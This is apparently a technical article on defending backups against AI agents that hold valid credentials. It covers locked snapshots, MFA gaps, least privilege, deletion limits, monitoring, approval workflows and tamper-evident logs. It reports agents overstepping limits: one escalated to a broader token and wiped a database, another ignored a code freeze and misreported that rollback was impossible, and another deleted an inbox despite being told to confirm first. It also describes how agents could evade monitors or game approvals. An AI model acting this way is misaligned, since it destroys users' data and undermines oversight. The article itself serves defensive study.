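Some vendors present immutable backups as the answer to destructive agents. Snowflake, which runs a data platform and sells such backups, makes the argument well in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026). An agent needs broad authority to be useful, but that authority also lets it destroy ordinary backups "sitting in the same account, governed by the same roles". Snowflake therefore argues that a company should have one backup layer that no user, role or agent, including the account administrator, can alter.

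The argument is right for plain deletion, which is what happened in the three best-known cases. If Grigorev had kept a locked snapshot outside his database, he could have restored from it himself that night instead of waiting a day for AWS to find a copy he couldn't see. No other defense here gives as much protection from a single settings change.

A company with locked backups still needs other defenses. Locks don't help against a deleted encryption key or a stopped backup job, and they preserve bad data as well as good. They also have to be in place before anything goes wrong. According to Microsoft's training material, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login early enough can prevent the company from ever locking its vault. Even with a perfect locked snapshot, the dental clinics would lose any bookings made since the last backup.

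### Cost, mistakes and the duty to erase

Other people object that locked storage is too rigid to use widely, partly because of cost. AWS charges for the storage in a vault but not for the lock. The booking company already keeps each snapshot for 30 days, so locking it for the same 30 days adds nothing to the bill. The company loses the option of deleting snapshots early, which matters only if it would have done so.

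The expensive cases come from locking data for longer than necessary. A customer who posted *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock* on AWS's question forum had accidentally put a backup with unlimited retention into a vault meant to keep backups for six days, and was told that nobody, including AWS, could remove it. An agent could make the same mistake much faster than a person. If it had permission to set locks, it could lock files in S3 for up to 100 years, and the company could stop paying for them only by closing the account. A company that uses compliance mode should set a maximum retention period as well as a minimum, and should not give the agent permission to set locks.

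Sometimes nobody can know in advance when a lock should end. AWS notes that if a fixed lock is too short, the record becomes deletable before it's safe, and if it's too long, the customer pays to store something it no longer needs. In September 2026, AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) introduced an alternative. The customer places a hold on a file and chooses a duration, and the countdown starts only when someone releases the hold. If the booking company sets 30 days in compliance mode for a backup and an agent releases the hold, the backup stays locked for another 30 days, even if the agent shortens the duration first. The company can keep the backup as long as it's useful and delete it 30 days after releasing the hold.

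The conflict with privacy law is harder to resolve. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their personal data. If a dental patient asks on March 3, the booking company can delete the patient's data from the live database that day, but the snapshot from two o'clock that morning stays locked until April 2. Whether a regulator would accept the delay depends on the law and the circumstances, so a company that holds health data should get legal advice before it locks any backups. A delay of 30 days is easier to justify than one of seven years. The NCSC doesn't discuss erasure, but it advises deciding in advance how long to keep each type of backup, and a company that does this can at least give the patient a definite date.

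The company also has to make sure that restoring a snapshot from before March 3 doesn't bring back the patient's deleted record. It needs to keep a list of erasure requests outside the database, so that staff can apply them again before anyone uses the restored copy. The list should contain only what staff need to find the records.

The company could also encrypt each patient's record with a separate key and destroy that key when the patient asks for deletion, which would make the record unreadable in every locked snapshot at once. But some person or system would then need permission to destroy keys, and an agent that gained that permission could make every patient's records unreadable. For a business with a 30-day lock, it's safer to let the snapshots expire.

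## Which backup defenses assume an outsider?

Many of a company's defenses protect its backups only indirectly, by keeping strangers out or detecting hostile tools before anyone reaches the storage. They would fail the valid-caller test, because an agent with a working credential gets past them without doing anything unusual. Some become partly useful again if the company moves the check closer to the deletion or uses it to confine the agent.

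### A second factor at login

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Once the person has logged in, the system issues a token that programs attach to every later request. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft, explains that tokens let people use multiple services without logging in again for each one. If a developer at the booking company types a code at 9:00, an agent that later uses the same session doesn't have to supply one.

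An agent with its own account may never face the login check. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that access through programming interfaces often involves no person and no interactive login. They suggest other checks, such as whether the company has registered the machine and whether the request comes from an approved network, but an agent running where the company installed it passes both.

A company can restore some of the protection by requiring a recent code for deletions. AWS's *Secure API access with MFA* describes a rule that blocks destructive requests unless the caller's session began with a code, and that can also limit the session's age. With a one-hour limit, the developer's agent could delete a snapshot only within an hour of the code being entered. That is still enough time for an agent to delete backups, so the company should also keep sessions with that permission off the machine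 where the agent runs.

The MFA rule has gaps that matter for agents. When a caller assumes a role, AWS can check for an MFA code at that moment, but "no further MFA checks are made" afterward. Long-term access keys also carry no record of a code. AWS's *How do I enforce MFA authentication for IAM users* describes a customer's rule that worked on the AWS website but not on the command line, where many agents work. AWS's fix is to write the rule so that a missing record counts as a failure.

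A similar gap exists between accounts. Suppose the booking company's backup account admits administrators from the production account if they supply a code. AWS warns that anyone in the trusted account who is allowed to create virtual code devices can meet such a requirement. An agent with full control of the production account could therefore create a device and generate the code itself.

### What Sophos's 97% figure shows

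In Sophos's 2026 report, 97% of 503 ransomware victims whose attacks began with compromised credentials said they had multi-factor login "in some capacity" at the time. Having it somewhere in the company therefore isn't enough to prevent an attack. The survey covered only victims and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many attacks multi-factor login prevents.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies, 9,900 use multi-factor login and 100 don't. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second are attacked through stolen credentials, there are 99 victims with multi-factor login and three without. So 97% of victims had multi-factor login, even though it cut the risk by two thirds. The survey would also show 97% if 97% of all companies used multi-factor login and it made no difference.

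The answers also don't show whether the account the attackers used had a second factor. The *Active Adversary Report* from Sophos (2026), based on 661 incidents its teams handled, found multi-factor login missing in 59% of cases. Sophos attributes the apparent conflict to uneven coverage, since accounts for online applications often had multi-factor login but VPNs, firewall consoles and older applications did not. Sophos also says that methods of bypassing the second factor keep improving, but the survey doesn't separate the two causes.

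Storm-0501 fits the first explanation because it failed to log in as several privileged users and then found a non-human account with no second factor. Companies that create accounts for agents add more non-human accounts, so they should check what an outsider would need to use one. The 97% figure does not apply to an agent that is already logged in.

### Walls between networks

Network segmentation divides a company's network so that machines in one part can't connect to machines in another. If the receptionist's laptop has no route to the backup server, attackers who take over the laptop must take over something else before they can reach the server. But an agent that maintains the backup servers has to run on a machine that can reach them. Segmentation may not protect cloud snapshots at all, because the agent sends its delete request to the provider's control plane over the internet.

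Segmentation is more useful against an agent when the company isolates the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, recommends putting high-risk agents in separate domains and giving them no write access to logs. In one hypothetical case, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer support agent, then moves to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. Moving the booking company's agent off the developer's laptop would provide the same kind of separation on a small scale.

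Firewalls still seem to help against ransomware. In the Sophos survey, 61% of victims said their firewall had detected the attack before the ransomware ran, and attackers encrypted data in half of those cases. Among the 7% whose firewall never detected the attack, attackers encrypted data in 71% of cases. Sophos sells firewalls, and a company with a well-run firewall probably has other good defenses, so the firewall may not explain the whole difference. But an agent's request to delete a snapshot would look much the same to a firewall as the agent's other traffic to the cloud provider.

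### Looking for malware and encryption

Malware scanners look for programs that match known malicious ones or behave like them. An agent can do damage without malware. Grigorev's agent used Terraform, which he had chosen himself, and the PocketOS agent sent a standard request. Even criminals can do without malware. Microsoft reported that Storm-0501 destroyed cloud data and backups "without relying on traditional malware deployment".

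A scanner on the agent's machine can still catch malware that an outsider gets the agent to install. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email with instructions that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Scanning a backup before restoring it is also worthwhile, since attackers may already have been inside the system when the backup ran.

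Other security software looks for the effects of encryption. It measures the entropy, or randomness, of a file's contents, usually from how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. If value *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the file, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits per byte. A file that repeats one value scores 0, and one with all 256 values equally common scores 8, the maximum. Encrypted files score close to 8 and plain text scores much lower, so the software raises an alarm if the entropy of many files jumps toward 8 within minutes.

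Deleting a file leaves no data whose entropy can be measured, and bad edits may not change the entropy. Suppose the booking company stores phone numbers as plain digits, all equally common, which gives an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per digit. If an agent shuffles the digits within every number, nearly all the numbers become wrong, but the entropy stays the same because each digit is as common as before. But an agent that compresses old records to save space could set off a false alarm, because compressed data looks almost as random as encrypted data.

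The method is still useful against a crew that encrypts files in the usual way, or an agent that an outsider has tricked into doing so. It is much less useful for backups that the company already encrypts, because these backups score close to 8 both before and after an attack.

### Decoys and hiding places

A decoy is something nobody at the company has a reason to touch, such as a fake password file. Opening it triggers an alarm. Decoys work against outsiders because they have to explore and don't know which files are real. An agent looking for the cause of an error may read every file in a folder, including decoys, so it would trigger alarms while doing its job. And an agent that deletes a whole disk, as at PocketOS, destroys the decoys without opening them.

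Decoy credentials are more promising. Agents routinely read files, but trying a key that nobody provided for the task is a sign that an agent is exceeding its assignment. Suppose the booking company puts three fake tokens, each connected to an alarm, among its settings files and overlooks a real token left there. An agent that picks one of the four at random will try a fake first three times out of four. But an agent that chooses by name may go straight to the real one. The alarm also doesn't revoke any access by itself, and the company has to keep its list of decoys where the agent can't read it.

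Some companies hide their backups, for example by giving the storage an innocent name or leaving it out of network listings. This delays attackers who have to search for the backups. But the nightly backup job needs the location, so it is stored in a script or settings file that an agent may read as part of its work. An agent with permission to list the company's cloud storage can also look up the location through the control plane.

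The copies that saved Crane and Grigorev survived because neither customer's credentials could delete them. Hiding the copies only left both men uncertain, so it's better to tell staff where every backup is and to keep at least one that the agent can't delete.

### Permissions no wider than the task

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. Unlike the other defenses here, it passes the valid-caller test, because the control plane rejects any request outside those permissions. The protection depends on how narrow the permissions are, so a company that gives the agent an administrator's token loses it.

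A token can limit which actions an agent takes, which resources it reaches and how long its access lasts. The agencies' guidance recommends all three limits, with credentials that expire when the job is done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to set permissions for the current task instead of for the agent's lasting identity. The booking company's agent might get a token that lets it read and change only the test database, and only until five o'clock.

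Short lifetimes mainly limit the harm from forgotten and stolen tokens. Last year's migration token would be harmless if it had expired after the migration. But a token that lasts 15 minutes and can delete every snapshot is as dangerous during those minutes as a permanent one, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Many systems also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. If the agent can read the refresh token, it can keep renewing its access.

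### Why agents get broad grants

The same agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. A company that followed this advice would not let an agent administer its main database. Companies do it anyway, largely because narrow permissions hinder the varied work that makes an agent useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the temptation to give an agent many tools and credentials before anyone knows which it will need.

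*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The user connects it with an older type of token that covers every repository, or code project, the user can open. This gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarize the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. A newer type of token could limit it to those two, but the next task might be to repair some code, and the one after that might involve a different project.

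Each change of task then means another request for permission. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. Some of those approvals were surely right, so the figure isn't an error rate, but people who expect to approve every request have an obvious reason to grant everything in advance. People granted permissions this broadly before agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues also cite another vendor's analysis, which found that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held.

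Permissions an agent doesn't need matter more if it tends to use them anyway. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. Six models needlessly used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Infrastructure tasks, the category closest to managing backups, had some of the highest rates.

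The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, that higher privileges wouldn't fix. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also used a more powerful token after running into an obstacle. The tasks were simulated and newer models may do better, but a company that lets the agent choose its tools is relying on it not to use more privilege than it needs when something goes wrong.

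### What narrowing costs

A grant that is too narrow stops legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested ways to limit permissions on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Giving each agent whatever its department might need reduced exposure by 27.9% compared with granting every permission, with the riskiest permissions weighted three times as heavily as the safest. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted the permissions it required raised the reduction to 84.4%.

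But in a test on 100 of the tasks, the same small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, did so in 11 but granted more unnecessary permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks and be right about at least 90% of the permissions it granted. None of the settings he tried achieved both. An attacker can also make the model grant too many permissions by tampering with the task description.

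If the booking company gave its agent 100 tasks a week and 21 stopped because it lacked a permission, someone would probably give it broader permissions within the week. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging authorization systems on wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they stop.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise that they haven't yet tested. An agent would start with few permissions and use a budget to borrow others for a limited time. More powerful permissions would use more of the budget. Writing might use three times as much as reading, and administering nine times as much. Permissions would also use more of the budget as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data and being able to change outside systems. Some operations, such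 as deleting a whole repository, could be forbidden outright.

Noyan's figures come from predicting every permission for every task, but a company doesn't have to do that to protect its backups. The booking company could give its agent fairly broad access to test systems and withhold only the permissions that can lead to the loss of a backup, which would interrupt few tasks. It would also have to withhold permission to change permissions, or the agent could grant itself the others.

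### Why none of them should go

A company that has locked its backups still needs the defenses that do little against an agent, because ransomware crews are still active. Sophos counted 51 ransomware brands in its 2026 incident data, 24 of them new. Its survey put the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. A locked backup doesn't stop a crew from stealing patient records or closing the clinics' booking system for a week.

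Outsiders can also act through an agent. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the requests come from a trusted agent. Multi-factor login, segmentation or a malware scanner might have kept the attacker out of that tool. Those defenses wouldn't stop an attacker who only types instructions into a booking form, so the company needs the backup locks as well.

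The verdicts below apply only to an agent that already has valid credentials. A defense that adds little against such an agent may still be essential against a ransomware crew.

| Defense | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Keeps part | The agent uses a session or key that needs no new code, but a rule can demand a recent code for deletions |
| Network segmentation | Keeps part | The agent works from an approved machine, but the company can isolate that machine |
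| Malware scanning | Adds little | The agent deletes data with ordinary administrative tools |
| Detection of mass encryption | Adds little | Deletion leaves no file to measure, and bad edits can look normal |
| Decoy files | Adds little | Agents open many files in routine work and can delete a disk without opening any |
| Decoy credentials | Keeps part | Trying one suggests that the agent has gone beyond its task, but it may find a real one first |
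| Hidden backup locations | Adds little | Scripts, settings files and the control plane reveal the location |
| Least privilege with narrowly scoped tokens | Keeps its value | The control plane refuses anything outside the grant, so a broad grant gives the protection up |
| Short-lived tokens | Keeps part | Old tokens stop working, but a current one can delete everything it covers in seconds |

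## Can monitoring or human approval stop an agent in time?

Locks and narrow permissions stop deletions that a company has ruled out in advance. But an agent that manages storage still has to delete some data, and for those deletions the company depends on someone approving each one beforehand or noticing a wrong one.

### Two hundred seconds

The amount of data lost depends on how fast the agent deletes and how long it keeps its access:

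data lost = deletion rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke access)

The loss stops growing once nothing is left. Suppose the booking company also backs up 10 million dental X-rays, each as a separate file. Amazon S3 accepts up to 1,000 files in one delete request. If an agent sends 50 of these requests a second, it deletes 50,000 files a second and finishes in 200 seconds. (The 50 is an assumption, and providers slow down callers that send too many requests.)

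The company takes five minutes to respond, which would be quick for a small business. The alarm takes one minute to go off, the person on duty takes three minutes to read it and decide, and canceling the agent's access takes one more minute. By then the last X-ray has been gone for 100 seconds. To save even half of the X-rays, the company would have to complete all three steps in 100 seconds.

Any of these steps can take longer than planned. AWS's activity log doesn't record deletions of individual S3 files unless the customer turns that on, so an alarm based on the default log wouldn't go off for them. Revoking access can also be slow to take effect. In March 2026, Microsoft's access policies for agents applied only when an agent requested a token, so a new block wouldn't necessarily have stopped an agent that already had a token.

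Ransomware crews usually leave defenders more time. In Mandiant's ransomware cases where the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, the median intrusion lasted five days, roughly the time from break-in to ransom demand. Five days is 2,160 times as long as 200 seconds. Most of the five days go on the steps before deletion, which an agent with working credentials skips. Once a crew has an administrator's account, it can send the same delete requests just as fast.

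Outside attackers are getting faster too. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that a phishing campaign a year earlier had taken about 14 days. Comparable recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. These figures are for phishing, not ransomware, but they are a reason not to count on having days to respond to any attacker.

An automatic response would help with the X-rays. If a program cut off the agent ten seconds after the first deletion, the company would lose 500,000 files, or 5%. Cutting off the agent wouldn't help if a single request deleted everything, as at PocketOS, where the agent needed nine seconds to find a token and wipe the database, so a check has to happen before such a request runs.

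### Slowing the deletions down

Slowing deletions is usually cheaper than paying someone to watch for them around the clock. The storage service could limit how many files a caller may delete per minute, or it could delay making each deletion permanent. The table compares these two methods for the 10 million X-rays, first with the five-minute response and then with an agent that starts on Friday at 8 p.m. and isn't noticed until Monday at 8 a.m.

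| Protection | Lost after five minutes | Lost after 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 10 million |
| Limit of 1,000 files a minute | 5,000 | 3.6 million |
| 48-hour delay | None | 10 million |
| Both | None | 720,000 |

The delay fully protects the files until it runs out, then stops protecting them. Under the limit, files are lost from the first minute, but most are still there on Monday. With both, only the files deleted in the first 12 hours have passed the 48-hour mark by then.

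A deletion limit has to suit the data it protects. An agent could delete all 30 of the company's database snapshots in seconds under a limit of 1,000 deletions a minute, so a sensible limit for them might be one early deletion a day. The limit also has to cover indirect deletions. If an agent shortens the retention period, the service may automatically delete thousands of files, but a counter that tracks only the agent's requests would record only one request.

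If the provider offers no such limit, the company can write a small program that holds the deletion credential and counts requests. The agent asks this program to delete files and never sees the credential. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar choice for Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems. Microsoft moved control into the software around the model because human review limits what an agent can do alone and permanent credentials raise the risk.

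Deleting accounts should require a delay as well, since a company that loses its administrator accounts may be unable to reach its backups. *What's new in Microsoft Entra* (Arenas, 2026) describes a preview feature in Microsoft's login and permissions system that prevents anyone from permanently deleting a critical object for seven days after it is soft-deleted.

### When deletion is the job

Even a fast alarm is useful only if it can distinguish a harmful deletion from a routine one. The company may have asked the agent to delete old snapshots. If one of them is the last good copy, the request to delete it looks the same as a routine request, and the agent may honestly give the same reason, that the snapshot is old.

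A hypothetical firm manages backups for 200 small businesses (all figures here are invented). Its agent deletes one expired snapshot for each business every day, or 73,000 a year. Once a year it also deletes a snapshot that a client still needs. The firm buys a detector that catches 95% of harmful deletions and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones.

The detector raises 0.02 × 73,000 = 1,460 false alarms a year, about four a day. It catches the harmful deletion with probability 0.95. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

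0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1,460) ≈ 0.00065, or 0.065%.

Only about one alarm in 1,500 is real, because harmful deletions are so rare. Checking every alarm, at five minutes each, would take about 122 hours a year, or three working weeks, and would still leave a 5% chance of missing a harmful deletion. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 77,000 legitimate deletions.

More facts about each deletion can greatly improve those odds. It helps to know whether the snapshot belongs to the system the agent is working on, and how old it is, since last night's snapshot is rarely due for deletion. The most useful fact is probably whether any other copy from the same period exists.

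Suppose 90% of harmful deletions would remove a client's last copy, but only 0.1% of legitimate ones would, mostly for clients who have left. If the firm raises an alarm only when the detector flags a deletion that also removes a last copy, and the two signs are independent, false alarms fall from 1,460 a year to about 1.5. The chance that an alarm is real rises to about 37%, but the firm catches 85.5% of harmful deletions instead of 95%.

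A change to the retention period is easier to monitor. The booking company might change it once or twice a year, so a person can review every change without a detector. The same is true of stopping the backup job or scheduling an encryption key for deletion. Watching these settings also helps with harm spread over several steps. Microsoft (2026) notes that agents chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step. If an agent shortens retention on Monday and the service deletes expired snapshots all week, a detector that checks each deletion separately may not flag any of them.

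All of these facts should come from the storage service or the company's own records rather than from the agent, because an agent that has mistaken a good backup for an old test would report that it is an old test.

### What the approver sees

If a deletion has to wait for a person's approval, the agent's speed no longer matters. The X-rays stay in place until the person answers, whether that takes ten seconds or all weekend. The protection then depends on what that person knows and how carefully they read the request.

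People approving an agent's actions often know only what the agent tells them. The agent might ask to "remove unused snapshot old-test-2 to save storage", which sounds reasonable. A notice from the storage service could instead show that old-test-2 is the only copy from before a failed upgrade. Grigorev relied on his agent's description when he approved the command that destroyed his course platform.

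An attacker who controls an agent can also use it to write a persuasive request for approval. Microsoft reproduces a list of ten agent risks that includes abusing "user trust and authority bias to get unsafe approvals". A description of the requested action is harder to fake if it comes from the storage service rather than the agent.

People also stop reading requests when there are too many. The best available figure is the 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite for one vendor's coding agent, but that rate doesn't show whether people read the requests. Someone who reads every request and refuses all the harmful ones could produce it, and so could someone who clicks at random and approves 93% of the harmful ones.

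To tell these people apart, a company would have to plant requests it knows are harmful, with the deletion disabled, and count how many each person approves. It would need many such requests, because even if an approver refused 20 out of 20, their true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

The firm with 200 clients could instead cut the number of approval requests. If a person had to approve every deletion and spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take 100 minutes a day, and only about one request in 73,000 would be harmful. Few people would still be reading carefully when it came up. If the firm required approval only for deletions that would remove a last copy, the approver would see about 74 requests a year, and roughly one in 80 would be harmful. Other deletions would go ahead without approval, and the firm would rely on the remaining copies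 to recover from any harmful ones.

The system also has to enforce the wait. According to Nebulock, a security company, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted a user's entire email inbox in February 2026 even though it had been told to confirm before acting. The confirmation requirement was only an instruction to the model, like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit.

Companies sometimes keep records of approvals as proof of oversight. In the conceptual working paper *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) argues that such a record can show that a particular person approved a particular request under a particular policy, but not that the person understood the consequences.

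### Scoring agents by risk

Microsoft's controls from October 2026 combine a detector with human approval. The detector updates each agent's risk score as the agent works, using information from Microsoft's login, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behavior drifts from what its user or company intended.

Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists ways a company can restrict the agent in stages as the score rises. The company can let the agent read data but not change it, limit it to fewer systems, end temporary permissions early, or require a person to approve actions with serious consequences. At the highest scores, the system isolates or stops the agent.

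The stages are a sensible way to handle false alarms. If the imaginary firm's detector shut down the agent at every alarm, the agent would stop four times a day and somebody would soon turn off the detector. Suspending only the agent's permission to delete would be much less disruptive, since deleting an expired snapshot can wait an hour.

The controls can also act during a task. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains that an agent may start an authorized task, then read untrusted material or go beyond its assignment, making its original access inappropriate. Riley reports that a rise in the score prompts what Microsoft calls Guardian Agents to investigate, and that they can contain the other agent without waiting for a person. The company's staff still set the policy and the approval rules.

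It's hard to know whether any of this would stop a bad deletion. The controls were in private preview in October, according to Digital Matters. On November 17, *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (carolinestanford, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community site, announced that the risk score had moved to preview. There appear to be no published figures yet for how many harmful actions the controls catch, how many false alarms they raise or how quickly they act. The post says customers have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, but that doesn't measure how well the product works.

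Documentation for Microsoft's existing monitoring of agents gives some idea of the difficulty. As of May 2026, Microsoft compared each agent with its own normal activity and listed six signs of risk:

- access to unfamiliar resources
- a sudden rise in sign-ins
- failed attempts to reach something the agent isn't authorized to use
- signing in on behalf of a user already considered risky
- a match with known attack patterns
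- an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised

None of these six detections counts deletions. An agent that deletes snapshots every day would look normal on the day it deleted the wrong one. Microsoft also classed all six as "offline", its term for detections made after the event. The October controls use more information and are meant to act during the task, so they may do better.

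The third sign would work well alongside locked backups. If an agent tries to delete a backup it has no permission to delete, the system refuses, and the company gets a warning while the backup still exists.

A risk score also can't cancel access that Microsoft doesn't control. The PocketOS agent used a token issued by Railway, and that token would have kept working whatever score Microsoft gave the agent. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway would have helped. One of Microsoft's sandboxes keeps the monitoring outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent can't switch it off. Microsoft's newer controls can also restrict an agent without cutting off the employee whose computer it runs on, which makes it easier to act on an alarm that may be false.

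A small company may decide based on price. Digital Matters reports that the license that includes the new controls costs $99 per user per month, which would be almost $24,000 a year for the booking company if it had 20 employees. The license also covers many other products, and getting the controls through add-ons would be cheaper. But locking the company's existing snapshots would cost nothing extra.

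### Logs the agent can't change

After an alarm, someone has to find out what the agent did, and the agent's own account isn't enough. The Replit agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible when it wasn't. Brömme points out that the agent under investigation may also be the component that reports the action, so its reports are useful but can't show that the record is complete.

An agent with administrator rights may be able to edit the log or turn logging off. It could do so without trying to hide anything. For example, an agent that is short of disk space could delete old logs to free some, just as it deletes old snapshots. The company should send its logs to a separate account, where the agent's credentials can at most add records, and lock them for a fixed time. Where possible, the cloud provider should write the records itself as it receives each request. Each agent should also have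 its own identity, so that its requests don't appear under a developer's name.

A further protection makes changes to old records visible. A hash is a short code computed from a record that changes if even one letter of the record changes. If each record includes the hash of the one before, an altered Tuesday record will no longer match the hash stored in Wednesday's. An agent that controlled the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company also has to store the latest hash somewhere the agent can't change it. If it does that every hour, the agent could rewrite only records from the past hour without leaving a mismatch.

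Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as *C* = *M* ÷ *N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have been recorded and *M* is the number that were. *N* has to come from somewhere other than the log. Suppose an agent stops the booking company's nightly backup job after 20 days of a 30-day month. The log contains 20 genuine records of completed backups, but the schedule calls for 30, so coverage is 67% and the company knows that ten backups are missing or unrecorded. If *N* came from the log, coverage would be 100%. Even full coverage measured against the schedule wouldn't rule out an extra deletion that was never on the schedule or in the log.

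If an attacker planted instructions in a patient's appointment notes, a record of the agent's commands would show the deletion but not its cause. Brömme recommends being able to reconstruct which outside content an agent read, what instructions that content contained and what the agent did next. The booking company would need this information to find and remove the planted text. But a log of everything the agent reads would contain patients' notes, so the company would have to restrict who can see it and decide how long to keep it, as it does with the snapshots.

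## How can a backup design be tested against a privileged agent?

A company can work out on paper what a privileged agent could do to its backups, then confirm the answer by sending real requests. Reviewers assume that the agent sends every harmful request it can, whatever the reason. They then identify the newest copy that would survive, because the company would lose any data added or changed after that copy was made.

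### The company and its copies

Suppose the company that books dental appointments has improved its backups. Its database now holds 2 TB, or two million megabytes, and runs in the company's main AWS account, called production. There are three kinds of backup:

- At 2 a.m. every night, AWS takes a snapshot, which stays in production for 30 days.
- A job in production then copies the snapshot to a separate backup account. A compliance lock protects each copy for 30 days, after which a rule deletes it. The key that decrypts these copies is also in the backup account.
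- On the first of each month, an employee writes that morning's snapshot to a disk and puts the disk in a cupboard. The company alternates between two disks, so one is always disconnected.

An agent with administrator rights in production maintains the servers. The review supposes that it does its damage at 10 a.m. on June 20.

### What the agent can log in to

The company begins with the credentials the agent can reach, whether or not anyone granted them.

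| Credential | Where it is | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator role | Granted to the agent | Everything in production, including other accounts' permissions there |
| Database password | Production's password store | Every table in the live database |
| Copy job's key | The job's settings | Adding copies to the backup account, but not deleting them |
| Backup account's administrator login | Not found in production | Everything in the backup account except what the lock refuses |

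The last row needs the most work, because "not found" depends on where people looked. They should check the agent's machine, the password store and any sessions that developers have left open. They should also check the backup account's settings to see who can access it. If the account trusts a role in production, the agent can give itself that role, even though no file contains a password for it.

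### What the agent can do with each login

Next, the company lists the calls (requests) those credentials permit. Searching by effect helps, because many dangerous calls don't have "delete" in their names. A call can destroy a copy, shorten the time it is kept, stop new copies, lock the owners out or corrupt the data. The table shows what each kind would do in the current design.

| Call | Live database and replica | Production snapshots | Locked copies | Disks in the cupboard |
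|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy: delete the database and its snapshots | Lost | Lost | Safe | Safe |
| Shorten: cut snapshot retention to one day | Unaffected | All but the newest lost | Safe | Safe |
| Stop: turn off the copy job | Unaffected | Unaffected | None left after 30 days | Safe |
| Lock out: delete production's encryption key | Unusable | Unreadable | Safe | Safe |
| Corrupt: garble the phone numbers | Wrong at once | Wrong from the next night | Wrong from the next night | Wrong from the next disk |

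Two entries depend on details that a diagram of the backups might omit. The locked copies survive the deletion of production's key only because they are encrypted with a different key. If the copy job had reused production's key, the agent could have made all 30 locked copies unreadable without entering the backup account. Similarly, the disks depend on a passphrase that the company keeps on paper rather than in production's password store.

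Calls that corrupt data are the only kind that eventually affect every copy. If the garbling began on May 9, every locked copy would contain wrong phone numbers by June 20, and so would the June 1 disk. The May 1 disk would be clean, so the company could restore the phone numbers from it and keep the newer bookings.

### Four versions of June 20

Under the design as given, the agent deletes the database, the replica and all the snapshots in production. The newest surviving copy is the locked one from 2 a.m., so the company loses eight hours of bookings. Restoring 2 TB at 200 MB a second takes about 2.8 hours.

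The company would lose more data if the agent deleted everything just before the nightly copy finished, rather than at 10 a.m. If copying to the backup account also runs at 200 MB a second, each night's copy finishes at about 4:47 a.m. A deletion at 4:45 would leave only the previous night's copy, and the company would lose 26 hours and 45 minutes of data. The worst case for a nightly backup is therefore a day plus the time it takes to make the copy.

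**The agent can also enter the backup account**, perhaps because a developer logged in to it from the agent's server and never logged out. The agent tries to delete the locked copies, but AWS blocks the deletion. The newest copy is still from 2 a.m., so the loss is still eight hours of data.

But the company may have trouble reading that copy. As an administrator in the backup account, the agent can schedule the copy's encryption key for deletion after only seven days. It can also remove the staff's logins. Someone then has to use the root login, which the agent doesn't have, to cancel the key's deletion by June 27. If nobody does, the company has to use the disk from June 1 and loses 19 days and eight hours of bookings. Letting AWS own the key would remove that risk.

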